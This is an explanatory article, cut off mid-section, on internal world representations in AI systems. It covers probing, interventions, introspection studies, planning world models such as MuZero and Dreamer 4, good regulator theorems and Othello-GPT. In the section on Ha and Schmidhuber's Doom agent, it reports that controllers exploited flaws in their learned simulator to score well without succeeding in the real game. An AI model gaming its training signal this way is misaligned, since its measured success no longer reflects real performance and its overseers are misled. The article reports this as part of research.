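# Internal world representations in AI systems and their use for self-monitoring and correction

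## What is an internal model of the world, and who can inspect it?

An internal model of the world is a structure inside a person, an animal or a machine that corresponds to some part of its surroundings and helps determine what it does. Psychologists have explained reasoning this way since the 1940s, and computer scientists had applied the idea to machines by the 1960s. Researchers can now test the idea directly by recording every number that an artificial neural network computes, looking among those numbers for a model of something outside the network, and altering that model to see what happens. A system that holds information about itself as well as its surroundings might also be able to notice and correct its own mistakes.

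A robot vacuum cleaner can have a simple internal model of the world. iRobot's early Roombas moved more or less at random and changed direction when they met an obstacle or the top of a staircase. MIT Technology Review's *The Roomba Now Sees and Maps a Home* (2015) describes the Roomba 980, the first to work differently. Its software compared camera images to build a map of the room and work out where the robot was on that map. The earlier Roombas cleaned floors without any internal representation of the room.

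The map is an internal world representation, a pattern in the system's internal states that corresponds to some part of the world and that the system uses to produce its behaviour. The robot's position on the map is a very simple self-model, a representation of the system itself. Either one can be wrong while the other is right. If someone lifts a mapping robot and sets it down elsewhere, the map is as accurate as before, but the robot's position on it is wrong. *Sensor breakdown* (Hartwell, 2022) explains that the robot then has to drive off in a random direction until it finds an object and can trace the walls. Motion sensors can shorten the search because they register that the robot has moved.

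### Small-scale models

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its modern form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), which started from the fact that thought can predict events. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will carry a train translates the bridge into words or numbers, reasons to other words or numbers, and translates the result back into a real bridge. Some machines of Craik's day did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rose and fell as the water would. Craik called what the model and the tide have in common "relation-structure". The model works like the thing it imitates in the respects that matter at the time. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react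 to situations before they arise.

A floor plan fits this description. Distances on the plan are proportional to distances in the room, so a route that is clear on the plan should be clear on the floor, though it won't always be. Craik pointed out that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates. For example, a plan drawn on Monday doesn't show shoes left on the floor on Tuesday.

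Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, sets out a theory of how people draw conclusions that has the same idea at its centre. On this theory, people who hear a description build a mental model of each possibility that it allows, and as far as possible the structure of the model matches the structure of the situation. Suppose that four statements give the positions of five objects: B stands to the right of A, C stands to the right of B, D has its place in front of A, and E has its place in front of C. The model is a layout:

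```
A   B   C
D       E
```

Anyone with this layout in mind can see that D is to the left of E, though none of the four statements mentions that relation. The rival theory, that people apply formal rules to sentences, predicts that the problem gets easier if E is in front of B, because the proof then needs one fewer step. Experiments found no reliable difference. Such problems were much harder, however, when the description fitted two different layouts. Like the layout, the robot's map supplies relations that were never given directly, such as the distance between the sofa and the door when no sensor has measured it.

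Craik defined a model by its likeness to the thing modelled. In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky added the person who uses it. He defined an object A\* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A\* to answer questions about A that interest B. He argued that without B, the definition becomes circular or relies on vague talk of "essential features". A floor plan is useful for finding out where the walls are but not what colour they are. Similarly, a claim that a neural network "has a world model" is incomplete until it specifies which questions the model can be used to answer.

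Minsky then went from models of the world to models of oneself. If M is a person or machine and W\* is its model of the world, W\* can contain a model of M, which Minsky wrote as M\*, because M is part of the world. M\* can in turn contain W\*\*, a model of M's own world model, and W\*\* can contain M\*\*, a model of M's model of itself. M\* is enough to answer ordinary questions, such as how tall M is, but broad questions about what kind of thing M is require M\*\*. In a robot, M\* might consist of its width and current position. A robot with a little of M\*\* would also have information about that position estimate, such as that it is accurate to within a few centimetres except just after someone has carried the robot.

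Minsky observed that no machine can analyse exactly what it is doing at every step while it does it, because it would never get past the first step. With enough memory, however, it could examine a recorded earlier state in full detail. He also warned that a person's or a machine's convictions about its own nature are evidence only about its model of itself, which may be crude.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward, "world model" usually has the narrower meaning of a transition model, which predicts the next state of an environment from the present state and an action. A map with a position marked on it makes no such prediction on its own. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that representing the current state is enough to count as a world model. They also argue that good performance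 is not enough, since a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would say it had a model of the game.

### How a neural network holds information

iRobot's engineers wrote the mapping software, so they know where the map is. Nobody decides where a neural network keeps what it knows. Training adjusts the network's weights, the fixed numbers that govern its calculations, until its outputs are good, and any map that results is somewhere in the middle of those calculations without a label.

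Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that works on text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. Each layer does two things. An attention step copies information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the vector at "the robot". A second step transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer then adds its results to the vectors that came in. If h is the vector at one position before a layer, and u is what the layer computes from that vector and the ones before it, then what comes out is

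h′ = h + u

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can remain available to a much later one. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, but the activations differ for every sentence, so researchers look in the activations for a representation of the present situation. A single entry in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning by itself. A property such as "this review is favourable" more often corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of many entries.

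To find such a property, researchers train a probe: a simple classifier or regression that takes activations as its input. Imagine a vacuum cleaner that a neural network controls from camera images, with no map that anyone programmed. A researcher films the robot from the ceiling, records its true position at thousands of moments, and saves the network's activations at the same moments. The probe then fits a formula of the form

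estimated position = w · h + b

where h is the vector of activations and the fitting procedure chooses w and b. If the formula also gives the right position on runs that played no part in the fitting, the position is decodable from the network. The formula has to be simple. A powerful enough probe could work out the position for itself from the camera image, and its success would be no evidence that the network had done so. Even a simple probe leaves it open whether the network worked the position out or whether it was already plain in the input.

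A probe also cannot show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers use an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. They might shift the vector along the direction the probe found, so that it corresponds to a spot beside the door when the robot is really beside the window. If the robot then steers as though it were beside the door, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the network uses the information to steer. For this reason, Li and colleagues describe interventions as an important check on probing.

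### Three kinds of access

An outside researcher can read a system's representation with a tool such as a probe, another part of the same system can use it, as the robot's route planner uses the map, or the system can report it in words. In machines, any one of these can be possible without the others. People tend to confuse them because they often occur together in everyday life. Someone who knows where the door is can usually walk to it and also say where it is.

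The Roomba 980's software relied on a map during cleaning, but the owner could not see the map and the robot could not describe it. According to MIT Technology Review, the robot did not transmit its maps and deleted them when it had finished a room. Language models may also use internal models that they do not describe. In *LLMs have "mental" models*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) showed language models a working pulley system and a collection of unconnected parts, and asked which gave the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose the working system 84% of the time on average, but their explanations missed the reason and assumed that both systems were connected. Robertson and Wolff conclude that the models have an internal model of the pulleys that their explanations do not draw on. This is plausible, but they inferred it only from the models' answers and did not examine activations.

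Outsiders can also decode information from a network that the network itself does not use. The best-known possible example is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford and colleagues found in 2017 in a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. That neuron's activation was an excellent guide to whether the reviewer was pleased. Later work questioned whether the neuron contributed much to the network's predictions, and Li and colleagues call the results unclear.

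The gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model can report is better documented. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. None answered better than chance. Yet in the two models where Ferrara trained a probe on the activations, the probe detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Another model gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence in that answer was lower when there had been an alteration. Using that confidence to distinguish altered from unaltered runs gave a score of 0.647, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So a model's stated confidence can contain some information about an alteration even when its yes-or-no answer does not.

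Finally, a system can report on its internal states without having any access to them. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about language models, and they can describe themselves fluently from that alone. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' statements about themselves with their measured behaviour and found that the statements fitted other models about as well as the one that made them. The statements were also very stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, so consistency alone does not show that a model's account of itself is accurate. Researchers reserve the word "introspection" for a report about an internal state that is caused by that state and not merely inferred from the system's visible output.

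By that standard, a robot vacuum's voice prompt can be better grounded than an eloquent self-description. Tapo's *Voice Prompts for Issues (For LiDAR Navigation Robot Vacuum)* includes fixed sentences for trouble with the wheels, the brushes and the laser sensor. An engineer wrote these sentences, but a condition in the machine triggers them. Such reports can still be coarse. Vorwerk, another manufacturer, lists several causes for a single error message, including that someone moved the robot more than half a metre and that the robot got stuck and restarted too far from where it had stopped.

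An outside reading of a system is also easily mistaken for the system's own report when the reading is in English. A natural language autoencoder is a tool in which a language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), this describing model starts its training on summaries, written by another language model, of what the model under study would be thinking. Its descriptions may well be accurate, but they are an instrument's interpretations, not reports by the model under study.

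### Monitoring and control

A system can correct itself only if information about its own processing reaches something that can act on it. The standard vocabulary for this comes from research on human memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object-level, which does the learning or remembering, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, and control is the flow back, which starts, continues, stops or changes what the object-level is doing.

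Monitoring and control can exist without each other. Nelson and Narens describe a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it, and another that gives orders but gets no feedback. Some robot vacuums come close to the first, detecting a problem that a person then corrects. Dreame's *Troubleshooting How to Solve Positioning Failure* covers robots that signal when they lose their place, and its first remedy is for the owner to carry the robot back to its base station.

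A system can monitor itself, act on the result, and still do badly. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students were told to study each item for as long as they needed to be sure they would remember it. They later recalled 49% of the items. The students had used their own sense of what they had learned to decide when to stop, but that sense was a poor guide to what they would remember. For this reason Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own minds as data that need explaining, much as an optics researcher might study a telescope's distortions. They add that even a distorted report matters, because the person may act on it.

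Monitoring also has to detect different kinds of error. Dreame's list of causes includes significant changes in the surroundings and wheels that slip on a wet floor. If someone has moved the sofa, the robot's map is out of date, which is an error about the world. If the wheels slip, the map may still be accurate, but the robot has miscalculated how far it has travelled, which is an error in its own processing. The two errors can look the same to the robot, because in both cases its sensors find something other than what the map predicts at that spot. They need different remedies, since a robot that redraws its map every time its wheels slip will ruin a good map.

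Language models make both sorts of error too. A model that learned a false date in training is wrong about the world, and more thinking is unlikely to help. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the other sort. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word that means a belief in managing a country's international relations without input from others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. Yet it picked the right word, "unilateralism", from four options in every order they tried. It also produced the word in all 20 samples when they told it that the word began with "u", but in none of 20 new samples without that hint. Xia and colleagues cannot rule out that the model pieced the word together from the definition and the hint, but these results are hard to explain if the word was simply missing from its vocabulary. The model's own account did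 not help to identify the problem, because when they told it during the failed attempt that its answer was wrong, and gave it the option of saying that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word.

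## How does this differ from the world models used for planning and simulation?

A robot vacuum's map shows where the walls and furniture are, but not what will happen if the robot drives into a chair leg. Engineers who build "world models" for planning and simulation mainly want predictions of that sort. However, Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", since people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together.

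### A function from state and action to next state

In reinforcement learning, the core of a world model is the transition model, a learned approximation of

P(s′ | s, a)

The transition function gives the probability that the environment will be in state s′ at the next step, given that it is in state s now and the agent takes action a. Suppose a robot vacuum is 50 centimetres from a wall and drives forward 20 centimetres. If the floor is dry, the model might give a probability of 0.99 that the robot ends up 30 centimetres from the wall. If the floor is wet, it might give that outcome 0.8, and 0.2 to the wheels slipping and the robot staying where it was. The narrow definition of a world model in *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) combines this function with another that predicts the reward for taking action a in state s.

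A policy takes in the agent's situation and goal and returns an action, whereas a transition model predicts an action's likely result. Researchers call agents that have only a policy "model-free". An agent that also has a transition model can plan by trying out sequences of actions in the model before acting, much as Craik imagined. Its designers can also use the model to generate experience for the policy to learn from.

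A system can also make predictions without acting on them. A video generator, for example, can predict the next frame for a person to look at without using the prediction to choose an action.

Real agents rarely observe the whole state. For example, a camera captures only one side of a sofa. Some models therefore predict the next observation, such as the next camera frame. Others compress what the agent has observed into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the next latent state. Training determines what those numbers represent.

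### Training an agent inside its own model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built an agent of the latent kind and trained it on a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. They built the agent in stages:

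1. They recorded 10,000 games in which the player acted at random.
2. They trained a compressor to reduce each frame to a vector z of 64 numbers, from which a decoder could roughly rebuild the picture.
3. They trained a predictor on the compressed recordings. This was a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory h of what has happened so far. It learned P(z′, d′ | a, z, h), where z′ is the next compressed frame and d′ is whether the player dies.
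4. They added a controller, which multiplies z and h by a matrix of weights to get an action. It had 1,088 parameters, against about six million in the compressor and predictor together.

They then trained the controller without the real game. The predictor produced a compressed frame, the controller chose an action, and the predictor used that action to produce the next frame. An evolutionary algorithm tested many sets of controller weights and favoured those that kept the player alive longest in this simulation.

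The predictor's memory was useful to a controller. In a separate car-racing task, where Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers in the real game, one that received only the current compressed frame averaged 632 points and wobbled on sharp corners. Adding the predictor's memory as an input raised the average to 906. The controller achieved this without planning ahead, presumably because the memory already contained information about what was coming.

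In the Doom task, however, early controllers learned to exploit the predictor's errors. In some games they moved so that the simulated monsters never fired, and they could make a forming fireball vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither method works in the real game. The predictor had learned from random play and was only approximately right, so a search for high scores could find situations where it was wrong. The controller also received the predictor's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

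Their remedy was to make the simulation less predictable. A setting called the temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame. They trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
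| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulation but did slightly worse in the real game than a player acting at random, who scored 210. The simulated monsters had stopped shooting because the predictor never switched from "no fireball" to "fireball". More randomness made it harder for the controller to rely on any particular flaw in the predictor, but too much made the simulated game too difficult to learn from. Even at the best setting, scores in the real game varied widely.

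The agent used a model of its world at every step, but no part of the agent detected that the simulated monsters were no longer behaving like those in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber discovered the mismatch by running the controller in the real game. They suggested that large prediction errors in the real game could mark parts of the world that the predictor had not learned, but a controller that trains only in the simulation has no real frames to compare with the predicted ones.

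### What the predictor has to get right

Ha and Schmidhuber's compressor had to keep enough detail to rebuild the picture, whether or not the detail mattered for dodging fireballs. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has no such requirement. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

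```
s0     = h(past observations)
rk, sk = g(sk-1, ak)
pk, vk = f(sk)
```

In MuZero, the function h turns past observations into a hidden state s0. The function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy p, which gives a probability for each move, and a value v, which estimates how well things will go from there. MuZero chooses a move by applying g repeatedly to explore many continuations. In board games, it runs 800 simulations per search.

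Training adjusts all three functions so that, over five imagined steps, the predicted rewards match the rewards the system received, the predicted values match the later results of play, and the predicted policies match the improved move choices that the search produced. The hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect these predictions. It doesn't have to match the real state of the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

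MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, it played as well with its learned model as with a search that used the true rules, even when it searched for ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training. Extra search helped much less in the Atari games and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think may be due to inaccuracies in the model.

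Later work supports the suspicion that MuZero's model is reliable only in some situations. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model is poor at evaluating policies it has not encountered before. MuZero's own policy guides the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate, so the system avoids many of the model's errors without having to detect them.

Dreamer 4, another DeepMind agent, is closer to Ha and Schmidhuber's design. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to play Minecraft from recordings of people playing the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field later revised to cover Dreamer 4, puts the recordings at 2,500 hours. One part of the system compresses video frames and can decode them, so people can watch what the model predicts. A transformer predicts the next compressed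 frame from the earlier ones and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The policy first learns to imitate the recorded players and then improves by practising entirely inside the model. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practising in the game itself.

Several features of Dreamer 4 limit the damage an imperfect model can do. Each imagined game starts from a situation in the recordings, and training penalises the policy for straying far from a frozen copy of the version that imitated people. This probably keeps the policy away from many situations where the model has no data. Hafner and colleagues also add a little noise to the model's past inputs, so that small flaws in one predicted frame do less harm to the next. They chose these precautions in advance, and none of them lets the agent find out during play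 that a particular prediction is wrong.

In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts embeddings instead of pixels. An encoder converts each observation into an embedding, a vector that summarises it, and a predictor estimates the embedding of the next observation. Training compares the predicted embedding with the actual one, so the system need not work out the position of every leaf on a tree. Without a further constraint, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every observation the same embedding, so training must also keep the embeddings varied.

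Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, can control robots in places it was not trained on. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and collaborators introduced in March 2026, learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. But a predictor that is good enough for some robot tasks can still miss plain violations of physics. Along with V-JEPA 2, Meta released a test made of paired videos, where one video in each pair shows something physically impossible. People scored close to 100%, while V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance under many conditions.

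Interactive video models, by contrast, generate every frame. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, introduced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a scene that a person can move around in at 24 frames per second. Waymo adapted it in February 2026 to simulate rare events for self-driving cars, with matching camera and laser-sensor data. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, combines simulation with reasoning about physical situations and choosing actions. Hafner and colleagues judged in 2025 that such video models, including Genie 3, still struggled with the exact physics of objects and the rules of games, which made them less useful for training agents.

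The output of such a model does not reveal what the model represents internally. If a cup disappears behind a box and comes out on the other side, the network may have represented the cup while it was hidden, or it may have filled in a plausible frame. To tell which, researchers would have to examine the network's activations, as they do with language models. The table compares these systems with the robot vacuum's map and with the representations that researchers look for inside language models.

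| System | State only, or also transitions? | Built in, or found after training? | Can people read it? | Can the system consult it about itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum's map | State only | Built in | Yes, as a floor plan | Only about its position |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor | Both | Built in as a component, with its content learned | Roughly, through the decoder | No. The controller reads its memory but has no check on its accuracy |
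| MuZero | Both, as far as they affect reward, value and policy | Built in as a component, with its content learned | Not directly | No. The search uses it to compare moves |
| Dreamer 4 | Both | Built in as a component, with its content learned | Yes, through the decoder | No. The policy practises in it |
| V-JEPA 2 | Both | Built in as a component, with its content learned | Not directly | No. It supplies predictions for planning |
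| Genie 3 | Both | The whole system is the model | The frames, but not the internal state | No |
| Representation in a language model | Often state only | Found after training | Only with a probe or a similar tool | Has to be tested case by case |

Most of these systems consult their models in the sense that a search or policy uses the predictions. But the search or policy can use the model only to predict things about the world, such as what will happen after a certain move. In Minsky's terms, the systems have a W\*, a model of the world, but little or nothing of W\*\*, a model of that model.

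### Does competent behaviour require a model?

Language models and many robots have no component labelled "world model". If competent behaviour were possible only with such a model, researchers could infer from behaviour alone that one exists. The best-known attempt to prove that competent behaviour requires a model is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, such as a thermostat or the part of a cow's brain that controls body temperature.

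In their setup, the state of the system S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means making the entropy of Z as low as it can be:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂. It could then make the overall distribution of outcomes more uneven by shifting some probability from one action to the other. That would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every action that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. If there are several such actions, the regulator can keep just one without doing any worse. Its action is then a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

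They acknowledged that the result covers only the simplest optimal regulators, since a needlessly complicated one could do equally well. The more serious problem is that the theorem defines "model" very weakly. If someone keeps a room dark by leaving the shutters closed in all weather, the closed shutters count as a model of the weather. The regulation is perfect because the outcome never varies, and the action is a function of the weather, although a constant one.

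Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objects to the proof's premise that the regulator has perfect information, meaning that it can choose its action directly from the true state of the system. Under that premise, a regulator that simply copied its input would count as a model, even though it had reconstructed nothing. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. Thobani argues that a real model must make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use to guide its behaviour.

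There are at least two ways to repair the theorem, and they lead to different conclusions. Wentworth adds conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator has to make optimal decisions, receive information in stages, and incur a penalty for storing it. Later information must also be able to give the regulator any of a wide range of tasks. The regulator cannot tell in advance which facts it will need, so it has to keep everything relevant, and the penalty makes it discard the rest. Wentworth shows that what it stores must then be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the evidence so far.

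*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the theorem general but changes the definition of a model. It proves that whenever an agent regulates successfully, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment that change consistently with its sensory input. These beliefs may be trivial, which is how the paper explains simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model. Like Minsky's definition, this one depends on an observer. It is useful for describing an agent from outside, but it gives no reason to expect that the agent has access to the beliefs someone attributes to it.

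### Recovering a transition model from an agent's choices

A more recent theorem avoids the closed-shutters problem by requiring much more of the agent. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue many different goals, and defines a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities do not change over time, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes the state fully and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

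The agent's goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and turning on the dishwasher immediately afterwards. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as completing either of two sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

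To see how the method extracts a probability from such an agent, suppose that a vacuum at the edge of a thick rug gets onto it 70% of the time when it drives forward. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that involves 100 attempts. The robot can succeed in either of two ways:

- It turns left first, and then at most r of the 100 attempts work.
- It turns right first, and then more than r of them work.

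After the first turn, the robot keeps returning to the edge and driving forward in both cases, so only the first turn depends on how likely the attempts are to work. If r is 10, a competent robot turns right, because more than 10 successes are almost certain. If r is 95, it turns left. The researcher raises r one step at a time until the robot switches from right to left. If the true probability is 0.7, an optimal robot switches when r reaches 70, and the researcher can conclude that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

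If the agent is imperfect, the switch may come a little early or late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7 and goals of depth 100, this comes to about 0.065 if the agent always performs as well as possible, and about 0.092 if δ is 0.5. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the possible error at the same depth is more than four times P, even for a perfect agent, so an agent can meet the theorem's conditions without learning much about rare transitions.

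Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. By contrast, they also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

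Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This follows for agents that meet the theorem's conditions, but those conditions are demanding. The proof relies on the agent being competent at goals that resemble bets on how often an action will work. The agent does not need to handle the full range of goals, and other sets of tasks may also suffice. Still, the theorem does not cover a robot vacuum that cleans every floor perfectly but cannot handle such goals.

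Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot observe the full state, as long as δ is below one half. The result holds even if the agent's sensors give the same reading in every state. Such an agent can fulfil the goals in the proof by making the right first choice and then moving at random until it has completed enough attempts, because the setup does not penalise it for taking a long time. The first choice depends on the transition probability, so a researcher can still recover that probability.

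In this extreme case, the agent's choices contain an accurate transition model of how the world works, but the agent has no information about the world's current state. Cifuentes points out that it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, an accurate transition model is no longer guaranteed, because an agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

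Even for the original, fully observed version, Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model. They do not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. A researcher recovers the model by setting the agent many artificial goals, comparing its first moves and calculating a probability from the point where they switch. To consult the model this way, the agent would need to run the procedure on itself, and the theorem provides no way for it to do so. The recovered probabilities also describe only the environment, not the agent's own failure rate, δ, which a researcher has to measure separately by comparing the agent's results with the best achievable ones.

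## What would show that a network represents the world and not only word statistics?

Text carries much information about the world without stating it. Pages that mention Lyon or Marseille often also mention French politicians and food, while pages about Osaka rarely do. A language model that stored only which words occur together could therefore have similar activations for Lyon and Marseille, and a probe could use that similarity to place both cities in France. Such a model would contain some geographic information without representing where places are relative to each other.

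Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it represents the world or only word statistics, because it could predict well either way. They also need to decide beforehand what would count as representing the world. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), transformers and recurrent networks learned to predict the next move of a walker that wandered over a grid but had to reach a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. Both predicted as well as is mathematically possible. In the transformers, a linear probe could read the walker's position and the time elapsed straight after the first attention step, which is more information than predicting the next move requires. The recurrent networks did not separate out the position in this way.

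### A definition that excludes trivial cases

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model with a diagram of functions. In one example, a neural network steers a robot vacuum using camera images. The world W is the living room with the robot in it. The camera is an observation function α, which turns the room into an image X, and the network f turns the image into motor commands Y. Researchers split the network at some layer into f₁, the part before the split, and f₂, the part after it. Z is the space of activations between them.

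```
X ──f₁──> Z ──f₂──> Y
^         │
α         g
│         v
W ──φ₁──> M
```

M is the model, which here is the robot's position on a floor plan. The diagram has two routes to it. Someone in the room can measure where the robot is and mark the spot on the plan, which is the function φ₁. Or a researcher can apply a probe g to the activations. The network contains the world model M if both routes give the same answer for every state w of the room, at least to a good approximation:

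φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Without further restrictions, every network would pass, because a researcher could pick any function g and define M as its output. So the researcher must choose g and φ₁ from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. For g, these are usually linear functions. For φ₁, whose input is an entire living room, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest functions that a person can understand, though they admit that this is vague.

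Even a simple probe can succeed just because the information was already explicit in the input, as it would be if the robot also received its coordinates by radio. A world model therefore counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input X.

An input can contain more than it appears to. For example, a network that receives only a series of readings of a pendulum's angle might turn out to represent the pendulum's speed, but the difference between two successive readings already gives the approximate speed. More generally, the mathematician Floris Takens proved that for a smooth deterministic system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity normally contain a complete, if distorted, copy of the system's state. The grid walker's position would probably fail the test too, because it is the sum of the walker's moves and a linear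 formula could compute it from the input.

A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function computes M from the output Y. If the manufacturer had trained the robot to announce its coordinates, finding them in the activations would not be surprising, because the task required them.

Neither condition shows that the network uses M, so the definition also has a stronger and a weaker causal condition. M is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, which is too much to expect of a real vacuum, whose motor commands also depend on such things as how dirty the floor is. The weaker condition concerns one aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left or right. If h extracts the turn from the motor commands, M is *causal* when some function φ₂ gives the same turn from the position alone:

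h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend checking this equation for activations z that no ordinary input would produce, as an intervention does. They also allow for a *local* world model, which satisfies the conditions only in some situations, and speculate that this is the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

### Othello-GPT

Researchers used the board game Othello because its world is small enough for these tests. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves shows which squares are full but not whose discs are on them.

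In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each square was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that C4 lies just below B4. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization could not explain this result. They also trained a new network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on games outside its training data was still only 0.02%.

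*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the next step with an analogy in which something outside your window calls out legal moves while you play Othello. You look out and find two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the current position. This suggests that the caller keeps track of the board. To test whether it relies on the seeds, you could swap one for the other kind and listen for a change in the calls.

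To test whether the network represented the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates that never fell below 20%. A probe with one hidden layer, which can combine activations in nonlinear ways, reduced the error rate to 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe might have computed the board itself. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had partly addressed this by showing that the same kind of probe still had an error rate of about 25% on a network with random weights. The probe therefore could not compute the board from an arbitrary encoding of the moves, though it might have finished a computation that the trained network had only begun.

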